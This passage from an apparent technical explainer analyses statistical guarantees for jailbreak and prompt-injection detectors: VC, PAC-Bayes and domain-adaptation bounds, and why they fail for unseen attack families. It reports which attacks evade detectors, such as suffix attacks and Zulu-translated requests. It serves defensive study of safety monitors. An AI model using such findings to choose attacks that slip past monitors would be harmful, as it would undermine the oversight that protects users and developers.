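A vacuous bound is compatible with any error rate, including a very low one. Vapnik's bound has to hold for every distribution, including those where a probe can't learn to predict the labels of vectors it hasn't seen. For example, suppose linear classifiers can shatter a set of 4,097 activation vectors, each vector's label is fixed by a single coin toss, and $D$ draws from the set uniformly. After 1,600 draws, about 68% of the vectors have never come up. A probe that fits every label in the sample has zero training error, but it can only guess on the remaining vectors, so its true error is about 34%.

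Real prompts are much easier than this, because an attack tends to have activations similar to those of other attacks from the same source. Some of that similarity has little to do with attacking. Eleven of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts or only benign ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. This shortcut also works on new prompts from the same datasets.

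The VC penalty depends only on $h$, $n$ and $\delta$, so none of this affects it. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists properties that a good theory of error should have. The error it predicts should rise when the training labels are scrambled, and should change little when an already large network grows further. The VC penalty has neither property, because it is the same for scrambled labels as for real ones and rises with the size of the network until it reaches its ceiling.

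The large numbers in the table are poor predictions of a detector's error. They do show that training error and VC dimension alone are not enough to guarantee good performance, and that a useful guarantee also needs information about the data or the particular detector.

### Reserving prompts for a test

The easiest source of further information is a reserved sample, to which Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. A developer who only wants an upper limit on the error can use the one-sided version, whose margin with 10,000 reserved prompts and 95% confidence is

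$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times 10{,}000}}\approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The margin of 1.4 points given earlier covered deviations in both directions.

An exact calculation gives a tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality when errors are rare. John Langford's test-set bound, which Leboeuf and colleagues call "essentially perfectly tight", is the highest true error rate at which a detector would still have a 5% chance of making as few mistakes as observed. If a detector makes 200 mistakes on the 10,000 prompts, its true error is below 3.2% by Hoeffding's inequality and below about 2.25% by Langford's bound. For Fomin's probe, tested on 48,904 prompts, Langford's bound is about 2.2%, compared with at least 44% for Vapnik's.

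That figure applies to the mixture of prompts in the test sets, more than half of which come from one dataset of attempts to extract a password. It also assumes that the prompts were drawn independently. An audit of the full collection found that 10.5% of it consisted of exact duplicates shared between datasets, all of them benign. If a duplicate lands in both the training and test sets, the detector can classify it correctly by memorising it.

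The margin is wider for the TPR and for individual attack families, because each is measured on fewer prompts. If 500 of the 10,000 reserved prompts are attacks, the margin on the TPR is 5.5 points. For a family with 100 reserved attacks, it is 12 points.

Lamb and colleagues object that reserving data for testing uses up labelled safety examples when they are scarce. They add that a test-set bound depends only on the held-out error and the sample size, so it does little to explain why a detector generalises. This second objection has little force for a developer who only wants to know the error rate on familiar kinds of prompt. The scarcity objection matters for attack families with only a few dozen known examples.

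### Better bounds from the training data

The hypergeometric tail inversion of Leboeuf and colleagues is one of several other bounds that use only the training data. It tightens the steps of Vapnik's proof, applies to the same classes and makes no extra assumptions about the data. For a class with VC dimension 50, a sample of 2,000 and no training errors, it limits the true error to 16.5%, compared with 37% for Vapnik's bound. For the probe on 4,096 activations, a simplified version of the formula, with a ghost sample four times the size of the real one, gives about 29% if the probe makes no training errors, and the exact version gives a lower figure. The 29% improves on 44% but is more than ten times the measured error. The vacuous rows of the table remain vacuous because the class is too flexible for the sample.

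Large-margin bounds often rely on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of scoring functions can match random coin tosses on the actual sample. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) use it in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* to study attacks that manipulate a model's activations. For linear scores with weights of length at most $\Lambda$ and $d$ normally distributed features, they bound the complexity by a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the sample size.

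The number of features enters that formula only because the typical length of a normally distributed vector grows with $d$. If every activation vector has length at most $R$, the standard margin bound contains no $d$ at all:

$$L_D(f)\le L_S^{\rho}(f)+\frac{2R}{\rho\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $L_S^{\rho}(f)$ is the large-margin version of the training error, with $\rho$ fixed in advance. With 104,634 prompts and a margin of a tenth of $R$, the two penalty terms add up to 6.6 points, whether the probe has 4,096 features or 131,072. With a margin of a hundredth of $R$, they add up to 62 points. The bound therefore depends heavily on the margin's width, which the developer has to measure.

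Bounds based on the size of a deep network's weights have a mixed record. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite work by Nagarajan and Kolter in which some of these bounds rose as the training set grew, while the measured error fell.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the particular detector that training produces, whereas VC bounds depend on the whole class. The simplest PAC-Bayes bound is a variation on the union bound, which gives each of $M$ detectors an equal share, $\delta/M$, of the permitted probability of failure. The variation allows the shares to be unequal.

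Suppose the developer fixes a code in advance that describes every possible detector as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A detector with a $b$-bit description gets the share $\delta\,2^{-b}$. These shares add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every detector satisfies

$$L_D(f)\le L_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A detector with a short description has a small penalty, no matter how many other detectors the developer could have chosen. The general theory replaces the code used to describe detectors with a prior, a probability distribution over detectors that is fixed before seeing the sample. Training produces a second distribution, and the penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior.

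Storing the linear probe's 4,097 numbers at 16 bits each would give a penalty of 47 points, slightly worse than Vapnik's. Storing them at 2 bits each would reduce the penalty to 16.5 points. The guarantee would then apply to the rounded probe, so the developer would have to use that version and accept any extra errors from rounding.

Lamb and colleagues applied a sharper version of this idea to guardrail models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These models classified a prompt and its response as safe or unsafe, which is a slightly different task from detecting an attack in the prompt alone. The researchers treated the original model as part of the fixed code and counted only the bits needed to describe what fine-tuning had changed.

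Ordinary LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that learns a compact update to each weight matrix, was still far too complex. On BeaverTails, which has 300,567 labelled examples, its updates took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. Even the shortest would add a penalty of 96 points in the formula above, and the researchers' own bounds for LoRA were all vacuous. They therefore developed LoRA-GT, which learns as few as one number per layer and rounds each number to a few bits. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, the smallest version takes 80 bits.

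With LoRA-GT, the bound on the error for BeaverTails was between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the model. An 80-bit update adds only about 1 point to the bound at that sample size, so most of each bound comes from mistakes that the judges actually made. Test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than with ordinary LoRA. The method also gave non-vacuous bounds on Egida, a set of jailbreak attempts, with only 792 examples. An 80-bit update adds about 20 points to the bound at that sample size, according to the simple formula.

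These results show that a billion-parameter model can have a useful bound, contrary to the usual assumption. Across the study, the length of the update mattered more than the size of the model. However, the bound is valid only if the original model is independent of the sample used to compute it. Lamb and colleagues were not aware of any of their benchmarks being in the models' training data, but a guarantee computed on a public jailbreak dataset would be invalid if the original model had been trained on that dataset.

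The same accounting works for a judge with written instructions. The instructions add no bits if they were written without looking at the labelled sample, but they do if they were chosen by testing them on it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that there are so many possible prompts that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous on a small sample. For example, 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 take about 1,700 bits if every token is equally likely, which gives a penalty of 77 points with 1,000 labelled examples. A prior that favours ordinary wording and needs only 3 bits per token would reduce the penalty to 33 points.

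A bound can be non-vacuous while barely improving on random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds how well language models predict the next token, using the sparse features active inside them. For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 14.84 bits per token, just below the 15.62 bits of random guessing, while the measured loss was 7.37 bits. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing and therefore vacuous.

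Many bounds are also proved for an altered version of the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that an earlier result for the language model LLaMA 2 covered a version with weights rounded to 2 bits each, and may not hold for the original.

### Tightness and new attack families

All of these bounds assume that the sample and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Lamb and colleagues state explicitly that their sample may include jailbreaks of any kind, but that a new calculation is needed if the distribution of prompts, the system prompt or the model that produces the responses changes.

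A tighter bound on $L_D(f)$ therefore does not limit $L_{D'}(f)$, the error once a new family has replaced the known attacks. Suppose half of all prompts are attacks, and a detector has a true error of 2% on the old distribution. If it misses the new family entirely, its error rises to at least 50%, yet the bound on $L_D(f)$ still holds. Fomin's probe did markedly worse on datasets left out of training, but its bound would be equally tight if the probe had learned only to recognise which dataset a prompt came from.

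For a fixed detector, the new calculation takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. A hundred independently collected examples of a new attack family are enough to estimate the detector's TPR on that family to within 12 points, but the family is no longer unseen once those examples have been collected.

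## Does an unseen attack family break the i.i.d. assumption?

An unseen attack family breaks the "identically distributed" part of the assumption, because the detector then receives prompts from a distribution $D'$ that differs from the training distribution $D$. The "independent" part can also fail, with or without a new family, when many prompts come from one template. Some weaker guarantees still hold when the distribution changes, but only for prompts that could have appeared in training.

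### Where the proof fails

The VC proof compares the training sample $S$ with a hypothetical ghost sample $S'$ and randomly swaps prompts between the two. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Symmetrization. Pessimistic VC inequality* justify the swap on the grounds that the paired prompts are i.i.d., so exchanging them does not change their joint distribution.

Nowak (2009) explains why in more detail in *The Proof of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) Inequality*. We can take one prompt from each sample, score it 1 if the detector mislabels it and 0 if not, and subtract the ghost prompt's score from the training prompt's. If both prompts come from $D$, differences of $+1$ and $-1$ are equally likely, so a coin toss can decide the sign without changing any probability.

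The earlier detector's error rises from 2% on $D$ to 50% on $D'$ because it misses the whole new family. If the ghost prompts come from $D'$, the difference is therefore $+1$ with probability $0.02\times0.5=1\%$ and $-1$ with probability $0.98\times0.5=49\%$, whereas a fair coin would make these two outcomes equally likely.

The swap made a misleading training sample improbable. In the earlier example, a detector made 20 mistakes on the pooled prompts, and the chance that none of them landed in $S$ was less than one in a million. If all 20 mistakes are on prompts from the new family, none of them can land in $S$, because $S$ contains no prompts from that family.

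The steps after the swap still hold because they do not depend on where the prompts come from. A smaller hypothesis class affects only those steps, so it does not repair the proof.

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) traces the problem to Hoeffding's inequality, which does not bound the error under another distribution, even for a single detector chosen in advance. More training data does not reduce this error. In the example, the training error settles at 2% as the sample grows, but the error on $D'$ stays at 50%.

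### Two detectors that agree on every known prompt

One of the twelve attack families in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues consists of harmful requests translated into Zulu. Suppose a developer's training distribution contains no Zulu at all, and consider two detectors:

- $f_0$ labels every Zulu prompt benign.
- $f_1$ labels every Zulu prompt an attack, and agrees with $f_0$ on everything else.

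The two detectors make the same mistakes on any sample from $D$, so they have the same training, held-out and true error on $D$. On the translated attacks, $f_0$ has an error of 1 and $f_1$ an error of 0. A third detector could flag any fraction of the Zulu prompts and still agree with both on $D$, so the error on the new family can be anything from 0 to 1.

The training data contain no evidence about whether the first Zulu prompts to arrive will be attacks or benign, so they give the developer no reason to prefer $f_1$. Although $f_1$ would catch the new attack family, it also flags every ordinary question from a Zulu speaker. If the first Zulu prompts are benign, $f_1$ will misclassify all of them, while $f_0$ will make no errors.

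Complexity does not cause this problem. A class containing only $f_0$ and $f_1$ has a VC dimension of 1, and with 10,000 training prompts the union bound limits the gap on $D$ to 1.5 percentage points for both. The same problem arises in a linear probe if some feature is zero on every training prompt and non-zero on the new family. That feature's weight has no effect on the training error, so a large positive weight and a large negative one fit the data equally well. Weight decay would set the weight to zero, so the prediction would depend only on the other features. That may work well, but it results from the training procedure and not from anything in the sample.

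Measured detection rates on the Zulu family vary almost as widely as the construction allows. The malicious examples stored in MTK were plainly worded harmful requests. With thresholds meant to give a 5% false positive rate, MTK caught 75.2% of the Zulu attacks on Llama-3, 68.8% on Mistral, 10.8% on Vicuna and 3.4% on Llama-2.

A detector can fail on new prompts even when they don't look unusual. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points on a line. In a version with 1,000 points of each kind, known benign prompts score 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 1,999, and new attacks score 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,998. Each detector in the class flags every prompt that scores below some threshold. A detector that makes no mistakes on the known prompts must have a threshold of 1 or less, so it catches at most one of the 1,000 attacks, although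 a threshold of 1,999 would catch them all.

The new attacks in this example lie very close to the old prompts, and the correct label for each score never changes. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under these two conditions, even if it also receives unlabelled examples from the new distribution. A measure of the difference between two distributions therefore cannot bound the error without a further assumption.

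A defence can work on unseen attack families even without a guarantee. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rescales selected attention heads in a model. One version was trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak templates or optimised suffixes. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% for a version trained on plain requests and two jailbreak families. The defence evidently relied on something the attacks had in common with the plain requests. The VC theorem allows for this result but does not predict it.

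### What can change between training and use

*The proportions can change.* If only the share of attacks $\pi$ changes, which Kouw and Loog call *prior shift*, the TPR and FPR stay the same, and the new error follows from the formula given earlier. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% has an error of 3% when half of all prompts are attacks and 1.0% when one in a thousand is. If the mix of known attack families changes instead, the overall TPR changes, although the TPR for each family does not.

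*The prompts can take new forms while the labelling rule stays the same.* This is *covariate shift*, and an unseen attack family is normally an example of it. A request for help with a weapon is still an attack after translation into Zulu. Benign prompts can also take new forms. The rise in MTK's FPR on real users' prompts was typical. On one collection of such prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues found an FPR above the intended 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

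Under covariate shift, the change in a detector's error is the change in the probability of $A$, the set of prompts it gets wrong. Mohri's *Domain Adaptation* illustrates this for classifiers of this kind. A large shift in the prompts therefore does no harm if none of the added probability falls in $A$, but an otherwise small shift can be very damaging if it moves most of the attacks into $A$.

*The labels can change while the prompts stay the same.* Kouw and Loog call this *concept shift*. It happens to a jailbreak detector when a developer changes what counts as an attack, or tests the detector on data labelled by a different rule. On the conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues collected, a detector that flagged every attempted attack would be wrong 86% of the time if only successful attempts were labelled as attacks.

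Each kind of shift calls for different new data. For prior shift, the developer needs only the new share of attacks. For concept shift, Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation is impossible without labelled examples from the new distribution. For covariate shift, the developer can collect unlabelled prompts and give more weight to the training examples that resemble them. This may take too many examples to be practical, because the number of possible prompts is enormous. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related.

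### Remixes of known families

If the new distribution contains only known families in new proportions, a simple bound still holds. Let $L_k(f)$ be the detector's error on family $k$, and treat benign traffic as one more component, whose error is the FPR. With new shares $w'_k$ that add up to 1,

$$L_{D'}(f)=\sum_k w'_k L_k(f)\le \max_k L_k(f),$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The error on any remix is therefore at most the error on the worst known component.

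To use this bound, a developer needs a separate limit on the error for each family. With 500 reserved prompts per family, requiring the limits to hold for twelve families at once raises the margin from 5.5 points to 7.4. Small family sizes widen the margin more. The smallest family in the collection used by Tehabsim and colleagues has 19 prompts, which gives a margin of 38 points.

A detector can also perform far worse on one family than on average. On Llama-3, MTK's mean TPR across the twelve families was 74.2%, but its TPR ranged from 0.2% for SAA, a family of suffix attacks, to 95.6% for the family it detected best. Changing only the proportions of these families could therefore produce any overall TPR in that range.

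The same thing happens with judges. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when used to judge whether an input contained a prompt injection, missed 8.1% of jailbreaks and 80.5% of indirect hijacks. At those rates, it would miss 15% of attacks overall if nine in ten were jailbreaks and the rest were indirect hijacks, and 73% if the proportions were reversed.

The remix bound assumes that every prompt comes from one of the known families. A prompt that combines role-play with an encoded request comes from neither family, and a detector that catches both techniques separately may miss the combination. The seven families of Giarrusso and colleagues allow 120 combinations of two or more techniques. The bound does not cover a combination unless it appeared in the training data.

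### Prompts that become more likely

A more general bound does not require the developer to divide prompts into families. Suppose no labelled prompt is more than $B$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$. Adding up the probabilities of all the labelled prompts that the detector gets wrong,

$$L_{D'}(f)=\sum_{f(x)\ne y}D'(x,y)\le\sum_{f(x)\ne y}B\,D(x,y)=B\,L_D(f).$$

The error grows at most $B$-fold. With $B=10$, a true error of 1% can rise to 10% at most.

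No finite $B$ exists if some prompts had zero probability in training. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, deal with this by adding a separate term for such prompts. For a single detector, their result implies

$$L_{D'}(f)\le B\,L_D(f)+P_{D'}(\text{labelled prompt impossible under }D),$$

where $B$ now refers only to prompts that were possible in training. If 5% of the new prompts come from a family that was impossible under $D$, the limit in the example rises from 10% to 15%. If the new family makes up half of all prompts, the extra term alone is 50%. The bound assumes that the detector may get every one of those prompts wrong, and the two-detector construction shows that nothing in the training data justifies a better assumption.

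$B$ depends on whichever prompt becomes more likely by the largest factor, so one rare family can make the bound useless. Suppose a family grows from 0.1% of prompts to 10%, while everything else shrinks in proportion. Then $B=100$, and a true error of 1% gives a limit of 100%. Germain and colleagues offer a version of the bound that uses an average of the ratios in place of the largest. For a single detector and no impossible prompts, one case of it is

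$$L_{D'}(f)\le\sqrt{E_D\!\left[\left(\frac{D'(x,y)}{D(x,y)}\right)^{2}\right]L_D(f)},$$

where $E_D$ is the average over draws from $D$. This gives 33% in the example. The worst that could really happen is 10.8%, when the detector misses the whole growing family and makes its other mistakes elsewhere.

These bounds are useful only if the error on the old distribution is low. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a theorem for the case where the labelling rule is unchanged and no example becomes more than twice as likely. The theorem shows that for some hypothesis classes, no procedure that must choose a classifier from the class can guarantee a low error on the new distribution from old labelled examples alone, however many it has. This is consistent with the bound for $B=2$, which guarantees only that the error at most doubles, because in the theorem's hard cases every classifier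 in the class already has a substantial error on the old distribution.

The developer also has to know $B$, and estimating it requires prompts from the new distribution. Even with those prompts, comparing frequencies directly rarely works for text, because most prompts longer than a few words appear only once. Ben-David and colleagues similarly note that in large domains, the training and test samples are unlikely to share any points.

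### How an average can hide a family

A low average error can hide a high error on one family even when the distribution has not changed. Let $w$ be the family's share of all prompts and $L_k(f)$ the detector's error on it. The family contributes $w\,L_k(f)$ to the overall error, and the other contributions cannot be negative, so

$$L_k(f)\le\frac{L_D(f)}{w}.$$

A detector with 1% overall error may still misclassify half of an attack family that makes up 2% of prompts, and may miss all of a family that makes up 1% or less.

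This is the density-ratio bound in another form. Each of the family's prompts is $1/w$ times as likely under the family alone as under $D$, so a share of $w=2\%$ corresponds to $B=50$.

A bound on overall error gives a weaker guarantee for an individual family, because it must be divided by $w$, the family's share of prompts. Vapnik's bound of 44% for the probe on 104,634 prompts therefore guarantees nothing about any family that makes up less than 44% of prompts. Langford's test-set bound of about 2.2% is tighter, but it still allows an error of about 22% on a family that makes up a tenth of prompts. Measuring the error on each family separately avoids the division by $w$.

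### Prompts that resemble one another

Independence can fail even when every prompt comes from $D$. Attackers and researchers often write one template and insert hundreds of different requests into it, or keep one request and vary the wording around it. A detector that misses one of the resulting prompts tends to miss the others, so each further prompt adds less information than an independent one would.

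The *design effect*, a formula from survey sampling, measures the loss. Suppose the sample has $n$ prompts in equal clusters of $s$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the detector's mistakes on two prompts in the same cluster. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single 0-or-1 mistake, the sum of all the mistakes has variance $n\sigma^2+n(s-1)r\sigma^2$, because each prompt is correlated with the $s-1$ others in its cluster. This is $1+(s-1)r$ times the variance for independent prompts. The sample therefore measures the error about as precisely as a smaller independent sample of size

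$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(s-1)r}.$$

With 100,000 prompts in 20 clusters of 5,000 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 500.9 and the effective sample size is about 200. For a detector with a true error of 2%, the standard error of the measured rate rises from 0.04 to 1 percentage point.

Adding more prompts from the same 20 templates barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by $r$. Even a million prompts would be equivalent to about 200 independent examples. Spreading the original 100,000 prompts over 40 templates would nearly double the effective sample size, to 399. The same calculation applies with attack families in place of templates if the families are themselves random draws.

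The formula assumes that clusters are equal in size, that the detector's mistakes on any two prompts in the same cluster are equally correlated, and that its mistakes on prompts in different clusters are uncorrelated. It also assumes that the templates are random draws from the same source that will supply later templates, and that the developer fixed the detector before drawing the sample. Because the correlation is between mistakes, not between the wording of prompts, it can differ from one detector to another on the same data.

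The formula also describes only the variance, so substituting 200 for $n$ in Hoeffding's inequality or Vapnik's bound gives a rough guide, not a guarantee. The two-sided Hoeffding margin would then be 9.6 points instead of 0.4.

A strict version of the VC proof gives a much weaker bound. Swapping individual prompts would break up the clusters and change the joint distribution, so the proof has to swap whole clusters, which leaves 20 coin tosses instead of 100,000. Even for a single detector and a gap of 100 points, the proof's upper bound on the probability of failure is $4e^{-20/8}$, or about 33%, so it cannot give a 95% guarantee of any kind from this sample.

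SAA, the suffix family that MTK almost entirely missed on Llama-3, is a real example of clustering. The released prompts all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. On Mistral, Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and changed only MTK's stored reference examples. The TPR for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, which suggests that the detector tends to catch or miss the prompts together. If the correlation were 0.9, the 500 test prompts would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

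The researchers then built a set of 850 SAA prompts, each with a different request. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of them, but it caught 96.9% of the same requests without the suffixes. Varying the requests made little difference because the prompts still shared the feature that defeated the detector.

Because jailbreak prompts cluster by template, a random split puts prompts from the same template in both the training set and the test set. The held-out error then mostly measures performance on familiar templates. Putting all prompts from a template in the same set gives a better estimate of the error on new templates from the same source, but the developer has to know which prompts share a template.

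## Can the bound be repaired by measuring how different the new attacks are?

The bound can be repaired in theory, but the repair doesn't help a developer before the new attacks arrive. The repaired bound includes a measure of how much the old and new prompts differ, which requires a sample of the new ones, and a term that nobody can estimate without labels for that sample.

### The 2010 theorem

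A spam filter trained on one group's email may have to work for a new user, whose messages come from a different distribution. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses this example to introduce a theorem about classifiers trained in one domain and used in another.

Suppose a developer has $m$ unlabelled prompts from the old distribution $D$ and $m$ from the new distribution $D'$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every detector $f$ in a class $\mathcal H$ with VC dimension $h$ satisfies

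$$L_{D'}(f)\le L_D(f)+\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2h\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda.$$

- $L_D(f)$ is the detector's true error on the old distribution. A VC bound or a reserved sample can limit it.
- $\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is the H-delta-H divergence, measured on the two samples. Take two detectors from the class, and compare how often they disagree on old prompts with how often they disagree on new ones. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these rates for any pair of detectors.
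- The square root allows for the difference between the samples and the distributions they came from.
- $\lambda$ is the joint error, the lowest sum of errors on $D$ and $D'$ that any single detector in the class achieves.

A simpler related measure, the H-divergence, considers one detector at a time. It is twice the largest difference, across all detectors in the class, between the share of old prompts and the share of new prompts that a detector flags. For error rates, half the H-delta-H divergence equals the *discrepancy distance*, which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh defined in 2009 to cover other loss functions as well.

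Restricting the comparison to one class of detectors makes it possible to estimate the divergence from finite samples. A comparison over every possible set of prompts would give a larger value that could not be estimated this way. The restriction also avoids a weakness of the density-ratio bounds, which need a separate worst-case term for prompts that were impossible under $D$. Translated attacks that never occurred in training can still have a low divergence from the old attacks if the detectors in the class rely on features that translation leaves unchanged.

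### Why the theorem holds

Let $f^*$ be the detector that achieves the joint error, and let $L_D(f,f^*)$ be the probability that $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on a prompt from $D$. The proof has three steps.

1. If $f$ mislabels a new prompt, either $f^*$ mislabels it too or the two detectors disagree. Therefore $L_{D'}(f)\le L_{D'}(f^*)+L_{D'}(f,f^*)$.
2. By the definition of the divergence, $L_{D'}(f,f^*)\le L_D(f,f^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$.
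3. If $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on an old prompt, one of them is wrong. Therefore $L_D(f,f^*)\le L_D(f)+L_D(f^*)$.

Substituting each line into the one before gives

$$L_{D'}(f)\le L_D(f)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+L_D(f^*)+L_{D'}(f^*),$$

and the last two terms add up to $\lambda$. The estimation term appears when the sample divergence replaces the true one. Steps 1 and 3 are both forms of the triangle inequality. Only step 2 compares the two distributions, and it involves no labels, so unlabelled prompts are enough to estimate the divergence.

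In the Zulu example, suppose half of all new prompts are harmful requests in Zulu, which $f_0$ labels benign and $f_1$ labels attacks, and neither detector makes any other mistakes. The detectors never disagree on old prompts but disagree on half of the new ones, so half the divergence is 0.5. The joint error is zero because $f_1$ is always right. Leaving out the estimation term, the bound is 50% for both detectors, which is exactly the error of $f_0$, but $f_1$ makes no errors. The theorem has to hold for every detector in the class, so the bound is no lower for $f_1$ even though it labels the Zulu requests correctly.

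### Measuring the divergence with a classifier

To estimate the divergence, the developer can label every old prompt 0 and every new prompt 1, ignoring whether it is an attack, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier is wrong on a share $e_{\text{old}}$ of the old prompts and $e_{\text{new}}$ of the new ones, then

$$\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal H}\ge 1-e_{\text{old}}-e_{\text{new}},$$

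with equality for the best classifier in the class. Random guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1.

A classifier that tells new prompts from old ones with a 5% error rate on each flags 95% of the new prompts and 5% of the old ones, so half the H-divergence is at least 0.9. For linear classifiers, the H-delta-H divergence is at least as large, because the class includes a classifier that flags nothing, and any other classifier disagrees with it on exactly the prompts that the other flags. The bound on the new error is therefore at least 90%, even if the old error and $\lambda$ are both zero. Such accuracy is plausible, since a linear classifier identified which of Fomin's 18 datasets a prompt came from 89.1% of the time.

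If the two samples share the same benign traffic, the numbers are smaller but the conclusion is the same. When attacks make up half of each sample, half the divergence is at most 0.5. If a classifier can separate old attacks from new ones with 5% error on each side, half the divergence is at least 0.45. Missing every new attack would add at most 50 percentage points to the overall error, and the bound allows an increase of at least 45.

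A valid bound needs an upper limit on the divergence, but a trained classifier gives only a lower limit, because a better classifier may exist. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) proves a hardness result for the discrepancy distance itself. A developer can therefore use a domain classifier to show that the bound is useless, but a classifier that fails to separate the prompts does not prove that the bound is good.

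If a developer knows that every prompt in the new sample is an attack, they can measure the new TPR directly by running the detector on the sample. They don't need a bound, although a simple one without $\lambda$ follows from the definition of H-divergence. The old and new TPRs can differ by at most half the H-divergence between the old and new attacks. The theorem is only worth using when the new attacks are unlabelled and mixed with benign prompts.

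### How many prompts the estimate needs

The estimation term is large for realistic detectors. For the earlier linear probe ($h=4{,}097$), with 104,634 unlabelled prompts on each side and $\delta=0.05$, the term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\times4{,}097\times\ln(209{,}268)+\ln 40}{104{,}634}}\approx3.9,$$

which is nearly four times the largest possible error. The term drops below 1 at about 2 million prompts per side and reaches 0.1 at roughly 260 million.

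The published constant is twice as large as it needs to be. The lemma behind it has a factor of 4 for the whole divergence, but the theorem uses only half the divergence, so a factor of 2 is enough. With that correction, the term falls to 0.1 at about 61 million prompts per side, which is still far more than anyone could collect from a new attack family.

### An unseen family has no sample

Both the divergence and its estimation term depend on prompts from $D'$. Before the first attack from a new family arrives, the developer has no such prompts, so the divergence could be anything from zero to its maximum.

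Once attacks arrive, a developer can at least use a small sample to detect that they are new. Qian and colleagues built a monitor that compares the activations of incoming attack prompts with those from each known source. It averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching source fits badly three times in a row, so each decision uses 12 prompts. Its detection rate for unseen sources was 45.8%, compared with 64.8% for a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. When either monitor was added to an existing detector, the share of originally successful jailbreaks that were escalated rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. An alarm gives the developer a reason to investigate, but not an estimate of the detector's error on the new source.

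### The joint error needs labels

Calculating $\lambda$ requires the error of some detector on $D'$, and therefore labelled prompts from $D'$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to rely on a classifier trained elsewhere. In their experiments on the sentiment of Amazon reviews, they assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible, because a classifier that gives positive weight to all positive words and negative weight to all negative ones should work for reviews of both books and kitchenware.

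It is less clear that a single linear probe can recognise role-play, encoded requests and optimised suffixes. The joint error also depends on the hypothesis class. A large network may be able to label both old and new prompts correctly when no linear probe can, but its higher VC dimension makes the estimation term larger.

The joint error can be close to 1 even when the divergence is close to zero. In the earlier example with points on a line, benign prompts have odd scores and new attacks have even ones. Two threshold detectors disagree on the prompts between their thresholds. Any such interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even scores, so half the divergence is only 0.001. But every threshold that catches more attacks also flags more benign prompts, and the two error rates always add up to at least 0.999. A developer who looked only at the divergence would wrongly expect a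 detector to transfer almost perfectly.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proposed a bound that replaces $\lambda$ with two quantities: the lowest error that any detector in the class achieves on the new prompts, and how often the best detector for the old prompts disagrees with the best one for the new. Their bound can be much tighter than the 2010 theorem's. If the class contains only one detector, and its error is 10% on both distributions, their bound is 10% and the 2010 bound is 30%. But both quantities depend on labels from $D'$, so the obstacle remains.

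### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A better learning algorithm can't remove these terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues considered three conditions in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*: a small divergence, a small joint error, and covariate shift, meaning that the correct label for each prompt stays the same. They allowed the algorithm any number of labelled old prompts and unlabelled new ones.

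The points on a line come from the theorem that assumes a small divergence and covariate shift. A second theorem assumes a small joint error and covariate shift. In both cases, for any algorithm there is a labelling of the new prompts that meets both assumptions but, with probability at least one half, gives the algorithm an error of at least 50%.

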